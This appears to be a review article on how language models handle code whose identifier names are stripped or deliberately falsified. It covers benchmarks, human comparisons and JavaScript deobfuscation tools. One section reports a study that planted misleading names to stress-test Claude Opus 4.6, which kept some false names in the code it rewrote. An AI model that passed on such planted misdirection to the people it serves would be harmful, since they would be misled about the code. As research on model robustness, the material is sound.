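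The closest evidence from a 2026 frontier model is *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a case study of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced. The model rewrote obfuscated JavaScript that contained false names. It usually kept at least one false name in the code while describing the operation correctly in a comment beside it, so it could evidently work out what the code did despite the misleading names. But the study used only two programs, a pathfinder and a simulation that arranges the points of a graph, and both rely on well-known algorithms. They are closer to the contest solutions that older models could already summarise than to business code whose purpose is recorded mainly in its names.

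## Misleading names, and attempts to reduce dependence on names

When a model does worse after placeholders replace names, it may have relied too heavily on names, or it may have lost information that any reader would find useful. False names help distinguish these explanations. Suppose someone renames the discount function `priceWithTax` but leaves `b*(1-c)` unchanged. The name now suggests adding tax, but the code subtracts a discount, so a model's summary shows which it followed. A model that ignored the name would do about as well as it does with placeholders. If it does worse, the false name has misled it.

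*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues, 2023) was the first large test of how models handle misleading names. Each prompt began with a line such as `len, print = print, len`, which swaps the names of two built-in Python functions for the rest of the file, so there was little ambiguity about what the names meant. The study took 1,000 functions from GitHub and compared the probability each model assigned to the original code, which the swap had made wrong, with the probability it assigned to a corrected version. Every model assigned a higher probability to the wrong version. In the GPT-3 family and Meta's OPT family, this preference tended to be stronger in larger models.

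A probability score partly measures how common text is, and swaps like this are very rare. But the chat models of early 2023 also did badly when the researchers asked them directly which version was correct. GPT-4 chose correctly less than 4% of the time, and Anthropic's models did so 10% to 18% of the time.

### One program with another program's names

Face/Off's Confusing condition gives ordinary code misleading names. Shen and colleagues replace a program's names with those of a randomly chosen donor program, matching functions with functions and variables with variables in order of appearance, and leave everything else unchanged. The model then chooses between a description of the original program and a description of the donor.

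| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.84% | 81.35% | 52.39% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.63% | 98.63% | 73.27% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98% | 98.63% | 78.66% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.98% | 98.98% | 76.11% |

A model that relied only on names would nearly always pick the donor's description and score close to zero. GPT-4o mini therefore followed the operations in about three cases out of four, and the names in most of the rest. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 81% with no useful names but only 52% with false ones. The lower score is close to chance, probably because the false names misled the model about as often as the code led it to the right description.

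When placeholders replaced the names in the code, GPT-4o mini still recognised the right description almost every time, although it had more trouble describing the code in its own words. The choice was easy because the wrong description usually belonged to an unrelated program. Even so, false names made about a quarter of GPT-4o mini's answers wrong.

Some of those mistakes may have been reasonable. The functions come from larger projects, and many call other functions whose code the model was not given, so a function's own operations don't always show what it does.

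Shen and colleagues also found that the summaries overlapped more with the donor's description than with a random unrelated one. They overlapped most with the program's own description, so the models had not switched completely to describing the donor. Some of the overlap with the donor's description may be superficial, because a summary that repeats a misleading parameter name shares words with that description even if it describes the operation correctly.

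Code completion gives clearer evidence that the names misled the models, because placeholder names had done little harm in that task. Misleading names cut DeepSeek-Coder-V2's pass rate from 86% to 57%, and GPT-4o mini's from 88% to 73%. In one example, the visible code computed the average of a list, the first step towards its mean absolute deviation (the average distance from the average). When the function was renamed `even_odd_count`, GPT-3.5-turbo continued it by counting even and odd numbers.

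That continuation ignores the average the code has just computed, but the model had no description of the problem, and the function's name was the clearest clue to its goal. With placeholder names, GPT-3.5-turbo completed the function correctly, although code that starts by computing an average could continue in many ways. The model may have memorized the problem, which comes from HumanEval, a set of Python exercises that OpenAI published in 2021.

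Names mattered much less when nearby code determined the answer. Shen and colleagues chose 317 variables whose type (number, text, list and so on) was clear from nearby code, then asked three models from 2024 or earlier to identify each type. They replaced only the variable's own name, either with a placeholder or with a name that suggested a different type. Accuracy changed by between −3.2 and +2.2 points, and GPT-4o mini did slightly better with the misleading name than with the true one. Many of the types were simple, which made the test easy, but the result fits the idea that names have the most influence when the code's operations don't determine the answer. Predicting a program's output is harder, and on that task *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) links misleading names to more high-confidence errors.

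### False names that Claude Opus 4.6 kept

In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, the case study of Claude Opus 4.6 and two JavaScript programs, Luis Guzmán Lorenzo added the false names before obfuscating the code. The graph program, which simulates forces, used `attraction` for the force that pushes points apart and `amplification` for the setting that slows them down. The pathfinder used `penalty` for the estimated distance to the goal. The obfuscator moved these names into an encoded list of strings, so the model had to decode them before using them. Of the 192 runs, 183 used Claude Opus 4.6, with three to six runs per set of conditions, and the rest used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

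Guzmán Lorenzo tried four prompts on the graph program, three times each. The first asked Opus 4.6 to deobfuscate the code. The second also asked it to verify the names, and the third to check that each name matched the mathematics. The fourth warned that the list might contain deliberately false names. Both false names persisted in all 12 runs, although the model spent longer on the prompts that asked for checks. Yet in 15 of the 17 runs he scored for this, the response also described the operation correctly, for example with the comment "Repulsion force strength" beside `attraction`.

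Changing the task worked better than adding warnings. When the prompt asked for a fresh implementation, `attraction` appeared in one run out of five and `amplification` in none. For the path program, the false names disappeared from all five runs. The new versions kept the constants and formulas that Guzmán Lorenzo checked, so the model had not written a different program. Both algorithms have standard vocabularies, so the model had probably seen the right names in training. When the prompt asked for the code to be rewritten with correct names, those names appeared every time, but `attraction` also remained in four runs out of five.

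In exploratory tests, the model also corrected false names when the code was readable from the start. Each test was run once in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whereas the model had no tools in the 192 main runs. In a later pilot, a new instance of Opus 4.6 received readable code with false names and correct comments, along with instructions to verify each name. However, it noticed false names in only two of three runs and did not remove all of them in any run.

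These results can be read as a failure of reasoning, since the model could tell that the force pushes points apart and had instructions to check, yet still called it `attraction`. Another reading is that the model may have restored the text faithfully, since deobfuscation means recovering the source and the false names were in the source, and used comments to explain what the code did.

Opus 4.6 kept `combustion` for repulsion and `invoice` for the distance estimate in every run. Because these names fit nothing at all, this gives some support to the view that the model was copying names faithfully rather than being fooled by them. That view is harder to reconcile with the model only partly following a request for correct names. Copying alone also can't explain why the model replaced the names in all five runs when they all came from engineering, with `inductance` for repulsion. Perhaps a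 complete set of terms from the wrong field was easier to notice.

One person designed the programs, ran the experiments and scored the comments, knowing which names were false. A program counted the names in the code. Haiku 4.5 independently checked 20 responses and agreed with it on 17. In the other three, Haiku found `attraction` where the program had missed it, so the counts may understate how often false names survived. The single `attraction` in the fresh implementations could be legitimate, since graph layouts of this kind also contain a real attraction between linked points.

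### Following the conflict inside a model

These experiments compare models' answers, which don't show how a model weighs a name against an operation. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) traced what happens when the two conflict inside four open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They wrote 45 short Python functions in three versions: one whose names and comments matched the code, one with a word or two of that text changed, such as "even" to "odd", and one with the code changed instead. The models often followed the misleading words, but the researchers had kept only functions that misled at least one model, so the study can't show how common this is.

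They then used activation patching. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. The researchers ran a model on the matching version and on the conflicting one, copied the numbers for one token at one layer from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed. If it did, the copied numbers carried information that affected the answer.

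For output prediction, the positions that mattered in the early layers were at the changed word or piece of code. In the middle layers they were at a few tokens between the change and the end of the prompt, and in the late layers they were at the end, just before the answer. So a change of one word affects the answer through a small part of the network, which might help a tool detect conflicts between words and code. Patching shows where the information travels, but not why the model so often follows the words.

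The models may also hold the right information without using it. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to detect variable roles from the internal numbers of five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. A role is a common way of using a variable, such as adding up values or keeping the best value so far. The probes scored a variable with a given role above one without it about 91% of the time. Giving the variable a neutral name lowered this figure by only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points, although the other names and the comments stayed in place.

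The probes were less sensitive to the operations than this suggests. When Vasson and colleagues edited the code so that a variable no longer had its role, the probes usually gave that role a lower score but still reported it in 68% to 71% of cases. They had probably learned partly from the code that tends to surround a role. Strengthening the signals for particular roles while a model wrote code often changed the roles in its program, but also frequently broke the program. Like the pattern labels in the student exercises, a role describes behaviour rather than purpose.

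### Warnings and retraining

A warning might be enough to correct a model that has the evidence but gives names too much weight. Shen and colleagues tried two kinds of prompt on the summarisation task. One included examples of renamed code with correct summaries. The other told the model that someone might have altered the names and asked it to replace them with placeholders before answering. Several scores on misleading code improved, and scores on normal code hardly changed. However, even with the best prompt, GPT-3.5-turbo and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored lower than when the researchers replaced the names with placeholders themselves.

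An ordinary program can reliably replace local names with placeholders, so this step doesn't require a language model. Whether it helps depends on how often the names are misleading. When GPT-4o mini judged whether a description matched the code, it was right 88% of the time with the original names, 80% with placeholders and 68% with misleading names. At those rates, replacing all names would improve accuracy overall only if more than about two in five programs had names as misleading as those in Face/Off, which is far more than one would expect outside deliberately deceptive code.

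Retraining changed the balance more. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) three small models on code with its original names, code with placeholders, or an equal mixture of the two. The table gives the summary scores of DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B (2023) on ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording.

| Training code | Tested on original names | Tested on placeholders | Tested on misleading names |
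|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 22.22 | 13.63 | 12.31 |
| Placeholders | 20.73 | 17.87 | 15.95 |
| Equal mixture | 21.34 | 17.81 | 13.17 |

Training on placeholders roughly halved the gap between original and misleading names, from 9.9 points to 4.8, but lowered scores on normal code by 1.5 points. The other two models, CodeBERT and CodeT5, showed a similar pattern. Training on the mixture worked nearly as well as training on placeholders alone when the test code also had placeholders, but it did little against misleading names. The models may have learned to rely on the operations when they encountered a placeholder and on the name when it looked like a real word. Relying on such names would help with most code but hurt when the names are misleading. Some gap would remain even without this habit, since the references often repeat words from the original names.

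### Steering attention towards the operations

Another approach changes what a model attends to while it answers, without retraining it. In most language models, components called attention heads give each earlier token a share of a total of 1, which sets how much that token contributes to the next step. *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) presents CodeSteer, a method that shifts those shares towards the parts of a program that determine its result.

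First, a conventional analysis tool maps how values and decisions flow through the program. CodeSteer selects the parts that depend on the input and also affect the output, adds the conditions that control them, and gives the corresponding tokens a relevance weight. Then it adjusts about a quarter of the attention heads in some of the model's later layers, choosing heads that already tend to look at relevant code. If A(k) is the share that a head gives to token k, and p(k) is the token's relevance, the new share is

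A′(k) = A(k) × (p(k) + ε)^β / the sum of the same product over all tokens.

Here β sets how strong the steering is, and ε is a tiny number that keeps any share from becoming zero. Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its attention to a function's name and 0.4 to the expression the function returns, and their relevance weights are 0.1 and 0.3. If β is 1 and ε is small enough to ignore, the products are 0.06 and 0.12, so the name still gets one third of the attention, but the expression now gets two thirds.

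Rong and colleagues tested CodeSteer on four open-weight models from 2023 and 2024 by asking whether statements about the results of Java programs were true or false. In one set of programs, replacing names with meaningless strings cut the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 76.5% to 40.2%, and steering raised it to 78.3%. In a second set, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 74.5%, and steering raised it to 85.5%. Across all four models and four kinds of obfuscation, steering recovered between 28% and 107% of the loss on the first attempt. Telling the models in the prompt which tokens to focus on usually helped less than steering, and sometimes made the models perform worse.

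The jump from 40% to 78% probably overstates how much understanding the model regained. Random guessing would score 50% on true-or-false questions, so something other than missing names must have contributed to the 40%. Malformed output was much more common in the model's wrong answers than in its right ones, and steering may have helped partly by keeping the model on task. The researchers also compared steered runs on obfuscated code with unsteered runs on the original code. Steering might have improved scores on the original code too, in which case a recovery of over 100% would not mean that obfuscation had stopped mattering.

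Steering the model's attention made no difference when the obfuscation rewrote a sum as an equivalent but unfamiliar formula, or reversed a condition and swapped its two branches. Presumably the model already attended to the right code but misinterpreted it. On longer programs of 300 to 600 lines, obfuscation lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy only from 36.0% to 33.9%, and steering raised it to 35.8%.

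Steered models more often reasoned step by step and referred to the relevant statements. This supports the idea that weaker models sometimes fail because they don't attend to evidence they could use. But the CodeSteer tests used meaningless names rather than misleading ones, and they covered what code does rather than what it is for. In `b*(1-c)`, every part already affects the result, so extra attention cannot reveal the expression's purpose.

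### Training on obfuscated code from the start

Shen and colleagues adapted models that had already learned from millions of well-named programs. Paul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ObscuraCoder*, instead included obfuscated code in the original training. They assembled about 55 million pairs of programs in seven languages. Each pair contained a normal version and a copy with up to 90% of its names replaced by labels such as `VAR_0` and `FUNC_1`. The models learned to translate between the two versions in both directions, and also trained on ordinary code and text. For comparison, they trained conventional models of the same sizes, from 255 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on the same amount of material.

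The main test of robustness was ReCode, which measures how well a model completes code after a programming problem is altered in ways that shouldn't affect the solution. The largest ObscuraCoder model solved 45.3% of problems after changes to layout, compared with 34.7% for the conventional model. The scores were 36.0% and 26.2% after changes to syntax, and 20.1% and 14.7% after changes to function names.

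These gains are large, but they don't show that ObscuraCoder depends less on names. It also scored higher on ordinary code completion in five languages, with 23.6% against 16.7%. This relative improvement of 41% is slightly more than the 31% to 37% on ReCode. The training seems to have improved the model's coding in general, and the tests did not include summarizing code with missing or misleading names.

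Paul and colleagues also compared their method with DOBF, an older method that trains a model only to list the missing names. At 2.8 billion parameters, the DOBF version scored 37.9% on the layout test, about three points above the conventional model and seven below ObscuraCoder. The model apparently learned more from reproducing the whole program than from listing the missing names.

The researchers then trained the finished conventional models further on obfuscated pairs and found almost no benefit. They conclude that the exposure has to come early. But the extra training used 8 billion tokens, while ObscuraCoder had seen 88 billion tokens of obfuscated code and pairs, so the amount may have mattered as much as the timing.

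Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, argue that no amount of additional data or prompting can fully remove a standard model's dependence on names, because it stores a separate learned representation for every token in its vocabulary. They instead build independence from variable names into the network. For each variable, they make a copy of the input in which that variable has one fixed label and all the other variables share another. The same network processes every copy and averages the results. Renaming the variables only changes the order of the copies, which doesn't affect the average, so Işık and Li can prove that the answer stays the same apart from the names in it. The design did well on logic problems and outperformed GPT-5.2 on one task, but they did not test it on real programs.

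A model that ignores variable names could not mistake a discount for a tax because of a misleading name, but it would also miss the information in accurate names.

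## Experiments that ask models and people to predict a program's output

Renaming identifiers leaves a program's behaviour unchanged, so it should hardly affect how well a model predicts the output. If the model's score falls anyway, it may have been relying on the old names, or the new ones may have interfered with its predictions.

A lower score on obfuscated code doesn't prove that a model can't follow it. Rong and colleagues describe a short Java program with a function called `binomialCoefficient`. With that name in place, a model recognised the formula for the number of ways to choose two things from three, and answered 3. After an obfuscator had replaced the names and added dead code, the model worked through the conditions and the loop and again answered 3. (The paper is unclear about whether the model was Qwen2.5-7B or GPT-4.) Using the name took fewer steps, which left fewer chances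 for error. Across all four kinds of obfuscation, the study's models from 2023 and 2024 lost about 6 to 12 points on its true-or-false questions.

### Four ways to rename the same programs

Le and colleagues tested output prediction on 37 classes from ClassEval and 96 contest solutions from LiveCodeBench, the two collections they had used for summaries. They chose the more complicated programs, as measured by cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through the code. The table gives Pass@1, the single-attempt score, for the original names and each of the four renaming schemes.

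| Model | Original | Placeholders | Near-identical strings | Words from another field | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ClassEval** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 76.6 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 92.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.1 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
| **LiveCodeBench** | | | | | |
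| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Nearly every score fell, but by very different amounts. DeepSeek V3 lost less than a point on contest code with placeholders, while Llama 4 Maverick dropped from 80.2 to 56.4 with near-identical strings. Each program in ClassEval counts for 2.7 points, so many of its score differences amount to one or two programs.

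The near-identical strings lowered scores the most. On LiveCodeBench, they cut the four models' average from 90.4 to 76.3, while misleading names cut it only to 87.2. Both schemes remove the names' true meaning, so lost meaning can't explain the gap. More likely, names such as `11111111` and `111111111111` are easy to mix up, and a reader who confuses two variables will get the wrong result even if they understand the algorithm perfectly. The short names in minified code are less prone to this problem, so the placeholder column is probably a better guide to minified code. Its average losses were about 4 points on ClassEval and 7 on LiveCodeBench.

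### Old answers to new inputs

Le and colleagues suspected that familiar names help a model retrieve an answer it saw in training. To test this, they had GPT-4o write new inputs whose correct outputs differed from the published ones. They dropped programs with only a few possible outputs, such as true or false, because a model could easily give the published output by chance. Then they counted how often each model gave the published output for the new input.

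On LiveCodeBench with the original names, GPT-4o did this 13 times and Llama 4 Maverick nine times. With near-identical strings, each did it five times. With misleading names, GPT-4o did it twice and Llama 4 Maverick three times. DeepSeek V3 never did it on LiveCodeBench. On ClassEval, DeepSeek V3 returned two old outputs and GPT-4o returned one, all with the original names.

Some of the old outputs probably came from memory, although a model could also produce one by mistake, especially if the new input resembled the old one. Near-identical strings made GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick wrong more often on the usual contest inputs. If mistakes alone explained the old outputs, those should have become more common too, but they became rarer.

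The counts are small, and Le and colleagues don't say how many programs remained after the filtering. Memory also seems to explain little of the lost accuracy. Misleading names reduced GPT-4o's old answers from 13 to two, but its score on the usual inputs fell only from 82.9 to 82.3. The score should have fallen further if it had depended on remembered outputs. On LiveCodeBench, near-identical strings lowered DeepSeek V3's score by 7.5 points, although the model had never returned an old output there.

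The paper's conclusions conflict. Le and colleagues call accuracy "tightly linked to naming cues" when discussing the results, but at the end they write that scores for behaviour "remain largely invariant except where names are semantically active". Neither statement fits the whole table. Most renaming hardly affected DeepSeek V3, but most of it badly hurt Llama 4 Maverick on contest code, where the original names carried little meaning. Their advice to combine renamed code with new inputs is sound whichever conclusion is right.

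### Fifty students and seven small models

People also use names as clues, so it is useful to compare how much worse they do on the same task when code is obfuscated. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) gave 50 undergraduate computer science students 12 functions each, to work through with pencil and paper in 75 minutes. The functions came from a pool of 20, half in Python and half in JavaScript, all under 15 lines. Each function had five versions, and no student saw two versions of the same function.

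Jack Le, Anh Nguyen and Tien Nguyen's *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* then tested seven open-weight models on the same material. The models date from 2023 to 2025 and have at most 8 billion parameters. The table compares the students with the two best models.

| Version of the code | Students | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.46% | 63.8% | 45.0% |
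| Meaningless names | 38.68% | 64.2% | 44.0% |
| Misleading names | 38.02% | 51.8% | 34.2% |
| Altered control flow | 34.15% | 57.0% | 37.6% |
| Altered control flow and meaningless names | 31.09% | 56.2% | 33.0% |

Each percentage in the students' seemingly orderly decline is based on only 106 to 131 answers. If every answer is treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference between the top and bottom rows is about −2 to 21 points. The comparison also understates the value of names, because Nguyen and colleagues replaced the function's name with `myFunct` even in the "original" version.

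With meaningless names, students' accuracy fell from 43% to 21% in JavaScript but rose from 38% to 53% in Python. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names led students to guess quickly. That is possible, but the Python samples were small (24 correct answers out of 64 with the original names, 31 out of 59 with meaningless ones), and the obfuscated code in the two languages came from different tools.

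Response times better support the idea that students guess from names. Students spent about 140 seconds on an original function and roughly a minute longer on an obfuscated one. In most versions, correct answers tended to come faster than wrong ones. With misleading names, correct answers were slower in both languages, as one would expect if students had to stop trusting the names and trace the values.

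Some questions were laborious. One function, called with 14, adds up a number sequence until it reaches 927. Of the 12 students who saw it with original or misleading names, one got it right, and most of the others guessed small numbers such as 3 or 15. Such answers may reflect impatience more than a misreading of the code.

*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* highlights that its "expert" programmers did best on code with misleading names, scoring 55.56% compared with 40.48% on the original code. The researchers take this as a sign that experts reason from structure. But these experts were undergraduates, apparently those with at least a year's experience in the language: 15 students for Python and 11 for JavaScript. The percentages are consistent with 15 correct answers out of 27 and 17 out of 42. With three more mistakes, the group would have scored 44% on code with misleading names,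 the same as on code with meaningless names.

### Where the small models struggled

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, released in January 2025, reasons at length before it answers. Meaningless names did not change its accuracy, but misleading names lowered it by 12 percentage points. The drop was much larger in JavaScript (from 58% to 38%) than in Python (from 70% to 65%).

Le and colleagues found the opposite on contest code, where misleading names did the least harm. Nguyen and colleagues may have used more persuasive false names. They took all the names for a function from a single field, so that the names suggested a coherent story, and they gave the function itself a false name where the other versions had `myFunct`. Le and colleagues also used larger models, which may be harder to mislead.

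The model outscored the students on every version, even though its averages include prompts that cut its reasoning short. With a plain prompt, it scored 70% on the original code. But it may have had an unfair advantage, because the functions come from translations of HumanEval, which was public years before the model's release.

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen also asked whether models and people find the same tasks hard. They ranked the tasks by how often people got them right and by how often each model did, then compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation. This is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.30 and 0.47 for the four models trained to reason, and between 0.02 and 0.10 for the other three, which is indistinguishable from zero.

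A correlation of 0.37, the figure for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is modest, but the human ranking is itself rough because it rests on 600 student answers, about six for each of the 100 versions. Phi-4 Mini had the highest correlation although it was right at most 6% of the time, so agreement about which tasks are hard is little evidence that a model can do them. It also doesn't show that the model approaches them as a person would, since a long calculation is hard for any person or model that does it step by step.

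In Python, the obfuscator flattened the control flow. Models were right less often when the dispatcher had to run more blocks, though the correlation was weak (−0.20). In JavaScript, the obfuscator replaced simple operations with calls to helper functions, so `i < n` might become `op.lt(i,n)`. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 58% to 45% on the JavaScript versions but only from 70% to 69% on the Python ones. At least for this model, the helper functions were a bigger obstacle than the dispatcher.

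### Variable names in experiments with developers

Older experiments tested professional developers, usually by asking them to explain code or find a fault in it. In *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend* (Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt, 2017), 72 C# developers found defects about 20% faster when the names were whole words rather than abbreviations or single letters.

Schankin and colleagues (2018) report a similar result in *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*. Their 88 Java developers found a semantic defect, where the code runs but does the wrong thing, about 14% faster with descriptive names. The advantage disappeared when they looked for a syntax error, which breaks the rules of the language and can be spotted without a deeper understanding of the code. Developers need to know what the code was meant to do to recognise a semantic defect,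 and names are good evidence of that. Only the more experienced developers clearly benefited, perhaps because they knew what to expect from a name.

Other experiments found no reliable benefit from meaningful names. *Meaningful Identifier Names* (Beniamini, Gingichashvili and colleagues, 2017) compared versions of the same functions with different variable names, including single letters, and found no significant differences. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson (2017) asked nine professional developers to work out what six methods from real software did, with either the original variable names or single letters. The method names were hidden. For three of the six methods, the original variable names gave no significant advantage, which Avidan and Feitelson attribute to those names being poor or even misleading.

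Original names are sometimes bad, and deleting a bad name can help. This finding comes from only nine people, but it matters for any experiment that treats the original names as the truth. The names of a function's inputs also mattered more than those of variables inside it. This is plausible because a reader can often see how the code computes an inner variable but not where an input comes from.

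### Newer reasoning models

The model results so far all come from papers that share a co-author, Tien Nguyen of the University of Texas at Dallas, and the models are old, small or both. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) independently tests models from late 2025. It uses CRUXEval, a 2024 collection of short Python functions, and replaces the names in each function with common ones picked at random from 50 popular Python projects. The new names look natural but rarely fit the code.

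Gemini 3 Pro's score barely changed, from 99.2% before renaming to 98.4% after. GPT-5 Nano's score fell from 97.2% to 93.9%. GPT-5.2's score fell from 99.2% to 75.8%, which looks like strong evidence that a frontier model relied on names.

But the names may not have caused the drop. GPT-5.2 also dropped to about 80% when Spiess and colleagues kept the original code and changed only the inputs. It dropped to 76% when they kept the original code and inputs but altered the prompt to mention data types and errors. With that prompt, the model wrongly predicted an error in about 4% of the cases it had previously got right. The cause of its other new mistakes is unknown. The model may have memorised the published test in its usual form, so that any change made it harder to recall. It may also have reasoned less in some runs than in others, since the researchers left each model on its default settings.

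The amount of reasoning a model does can greatly affect how well it predicts a program's output. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), researchers at the company Intent Computing and two universities tested seven model settings on 400 cases in Python and C++, without letting the models run any code. On shorter runs, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since followed with newer models, predicted 93.0% of final outputs correctly with reasoning set to high and 46.2% with reasoning set to the minimum. On longer runs of the same programs, the high setting scored 77.0%.

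These programs kept their original identifier names, so the scores don't show what renaming would do. They suggest that comparing original and renamed code is only meaningful if the model reasons equally hard about both. The researchers also note that accuracy can't show whether a model simulated each step, found a formula or recognised the algorithm.

*Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4's judgements barely changed when researchers rewrote code without altering its behaviour, although the model's task was to decide whether an edit preserved behaviour, not to predict an output. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) reports much larger effects on open-weight models when the language itself was changed. Swapping the meanings of keywords lowered median accuracy on human-written programs by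 19 points, and obfuscating the keywords lowered it by 32. This is a harsher test than renaming variables, because keywords such as `if` and `while` control what a program does, but it shows how much these models depend on familiar words having their usual meanings.

### A correct output without the purpose

A reader can trace a program correctly without knowing what it is for. When names in ClassEval code were changed, GPT-4o evidently kept much of its ability to follow code whose purpose it no longer stated. No renaming scheme lowered its output-prediction score by more than 6.4 points, but its score for summarizing whole classes fell by 28.6. The two drops aren't directly comparable, because the scales differ and the output test used only the more complicated classes.

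Output prediction can penalise a model for inferring the developer's intent. Suppose `binomialCoefficient` contained a bug. A model that relied on the name and used the formula would give the result the developer wanted, and the test would mark it wrong. For the discount function with the mistaken plus sign, the correct prediction is 100, and a model that answers 100 gets the same mark whether or not it noticed the mistake.

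## Restoring minified and obfuscated JavaScript

Tools that turn a whole minified script into a readable one are older than large language models. The best-known early example, *JSNice*, came out of SRI Lab at ETH Zurich in 2014. It learned from open-source programs which names usually go with which uses. Given `function f(a,b,c){b.open('GET',a,false);b.send(c);}`, it suggests `fileUrl`, `req` and `message`, choosing all three together so that they fit one another. It restored 63.4% of names exactly. Leaving the minified names alone would have scored 25.3%, presumably because developers had chosen many one-letter names themselves. *CONTEXT2NAME* (Bavishi, Pradel and Sen, 2018) used neural networks whose input was the five tokens on either side of a variable, in up to five places where it appeared. It restored 47.5% of names exactly on a different set of programs, but did about as well as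 JSNice when both were tested on the same programs.

### How a current pipeline works

Some newer tools use a language model for the names and conventional software for everything else. In Humanify, an open-source program, the model only suggests names, and Babel, a JavaScript compiler, makes the changes, according to the program's documentation, *HumanifyJS*. Zhou, Ying and colleagues (2025) adapted Humanify's renaming method for JSIMPLIFIER, a tool for analysing malicious scripts, and describe the surrounding steps in detail in *From Obfuscated to Obvious*.

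Developers usually bundle many source files into one before putting them on a website, so the first step is to separate them. JSIMPLIFIER does this with WebCrack, a tool that recognises the patterns common bundlers leave.

Next, the tool undoes mechanical transformations. The expression `683517 ^ 683398` always equals 123, and `console['\x6c\x6f\x67']` is `console.log` with `log` written as character codes. Ordinary software can make such replacements by rule. If JSIMPLIFIER can't work out a value by inspecting the code, it runs a small piece of the script in isolation and inserts the result.

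The language model suggests names only after that. For the minified discount function, a surviving call such as `a(t.price,t.discountRate)` would be good evidence for the names `price` and `rate`. A tool should also leave already meaningful names unchanged. For Java, Queyrut and colleagues treat finding the obfuscated names as a separate task.

The last step is to rename variables through the syntax tree, a representation of the program's structure that a parser builds from the text. Babel can use the tree to rename every use of one variable `b` without changing any other `b`, such as one in quoted text or an unrelated function. Because the model never edits the arithmetic, a bad suggestion should make the code misleading but not break it, except in programs that inspect their own names.

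### Code that still runs

In JsDeObsBench, Chen and colleagues tested the riskier approach of having the model rewrite the whole program. They applied seven transformations to 1,298 contest solutions, each with its own tests: compaction, renaming, string encryption, dead code, control-flow flattening, code that disrupts debugging tools, and "self-defending" code, which is designed to stop working if reformatted. The table gives average scores for programs with one transformation each. The last two rows are conventional tools that don't use a language model.

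| Model or tool | Valid syntax | Passes its tests | Simplification | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.0% | 93.4% | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Codestral 22B | 99.0% | 84.2% | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 99.1% | 64.3% | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 98.7% | 60.1% | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.5% | 43.7% | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Mistral 7B | 97.2% | 30.0% | 0.25 | 0.45 |
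| Synchrony | 100% | 83.5% | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| JS-deobfuscator | 100% | 84.0% | 0.02 | 0.49 |

The models date from 2023 and 2024. The smaller ones often produced valid JavaScript that did the wrong thing. In one case, the original program joined three pieces of text in the order third, first, second. The model decoded two character codes incorrectly, and its version joined the pieces in the order second, first, third. The result looked reasonable, and only running it would reveal the mistake.

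GPT-4o's scores include some refusals, because deobfuscation requests triggered its safety filter. The conventional tools passed nearly all the tests except on self-defending code, where only two of the 1,298 programs still worked. But a tool can pass by changing very little, since the obfuscated program itself would pass every test. JS-deobfuscator shortened the programs by only 2% on average.

The models did much worse on code obfuscated with several transformations at once. With six, only about 20% of GPT-4o's rewritten programs passed their tests, and the other models averaged 2%. The models also struggled with malware. Chen and colleagues compared what each malicious script did before and after the models rewrote it, such as which web addresses it requested. The models preserved this behaviour in 15% of cases on average, compared with 63% for the contest solutions, though GPT-4o refused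 many of the malware requests.

### Leaving the rewriting to a compiler

Google avoids most of these errors by giving the model a much smaller task. *CASCADE* (Jiang, Kovuri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that recovers encrypted strings from scripts obfuscated with JavaScript Obfuscator (called Obfuscator.IO in the paper). The obfuscator adds up to three helper functions to a script. One stores all the strings in a list, another rotates the list into the right order, and the third fetches a string by number.

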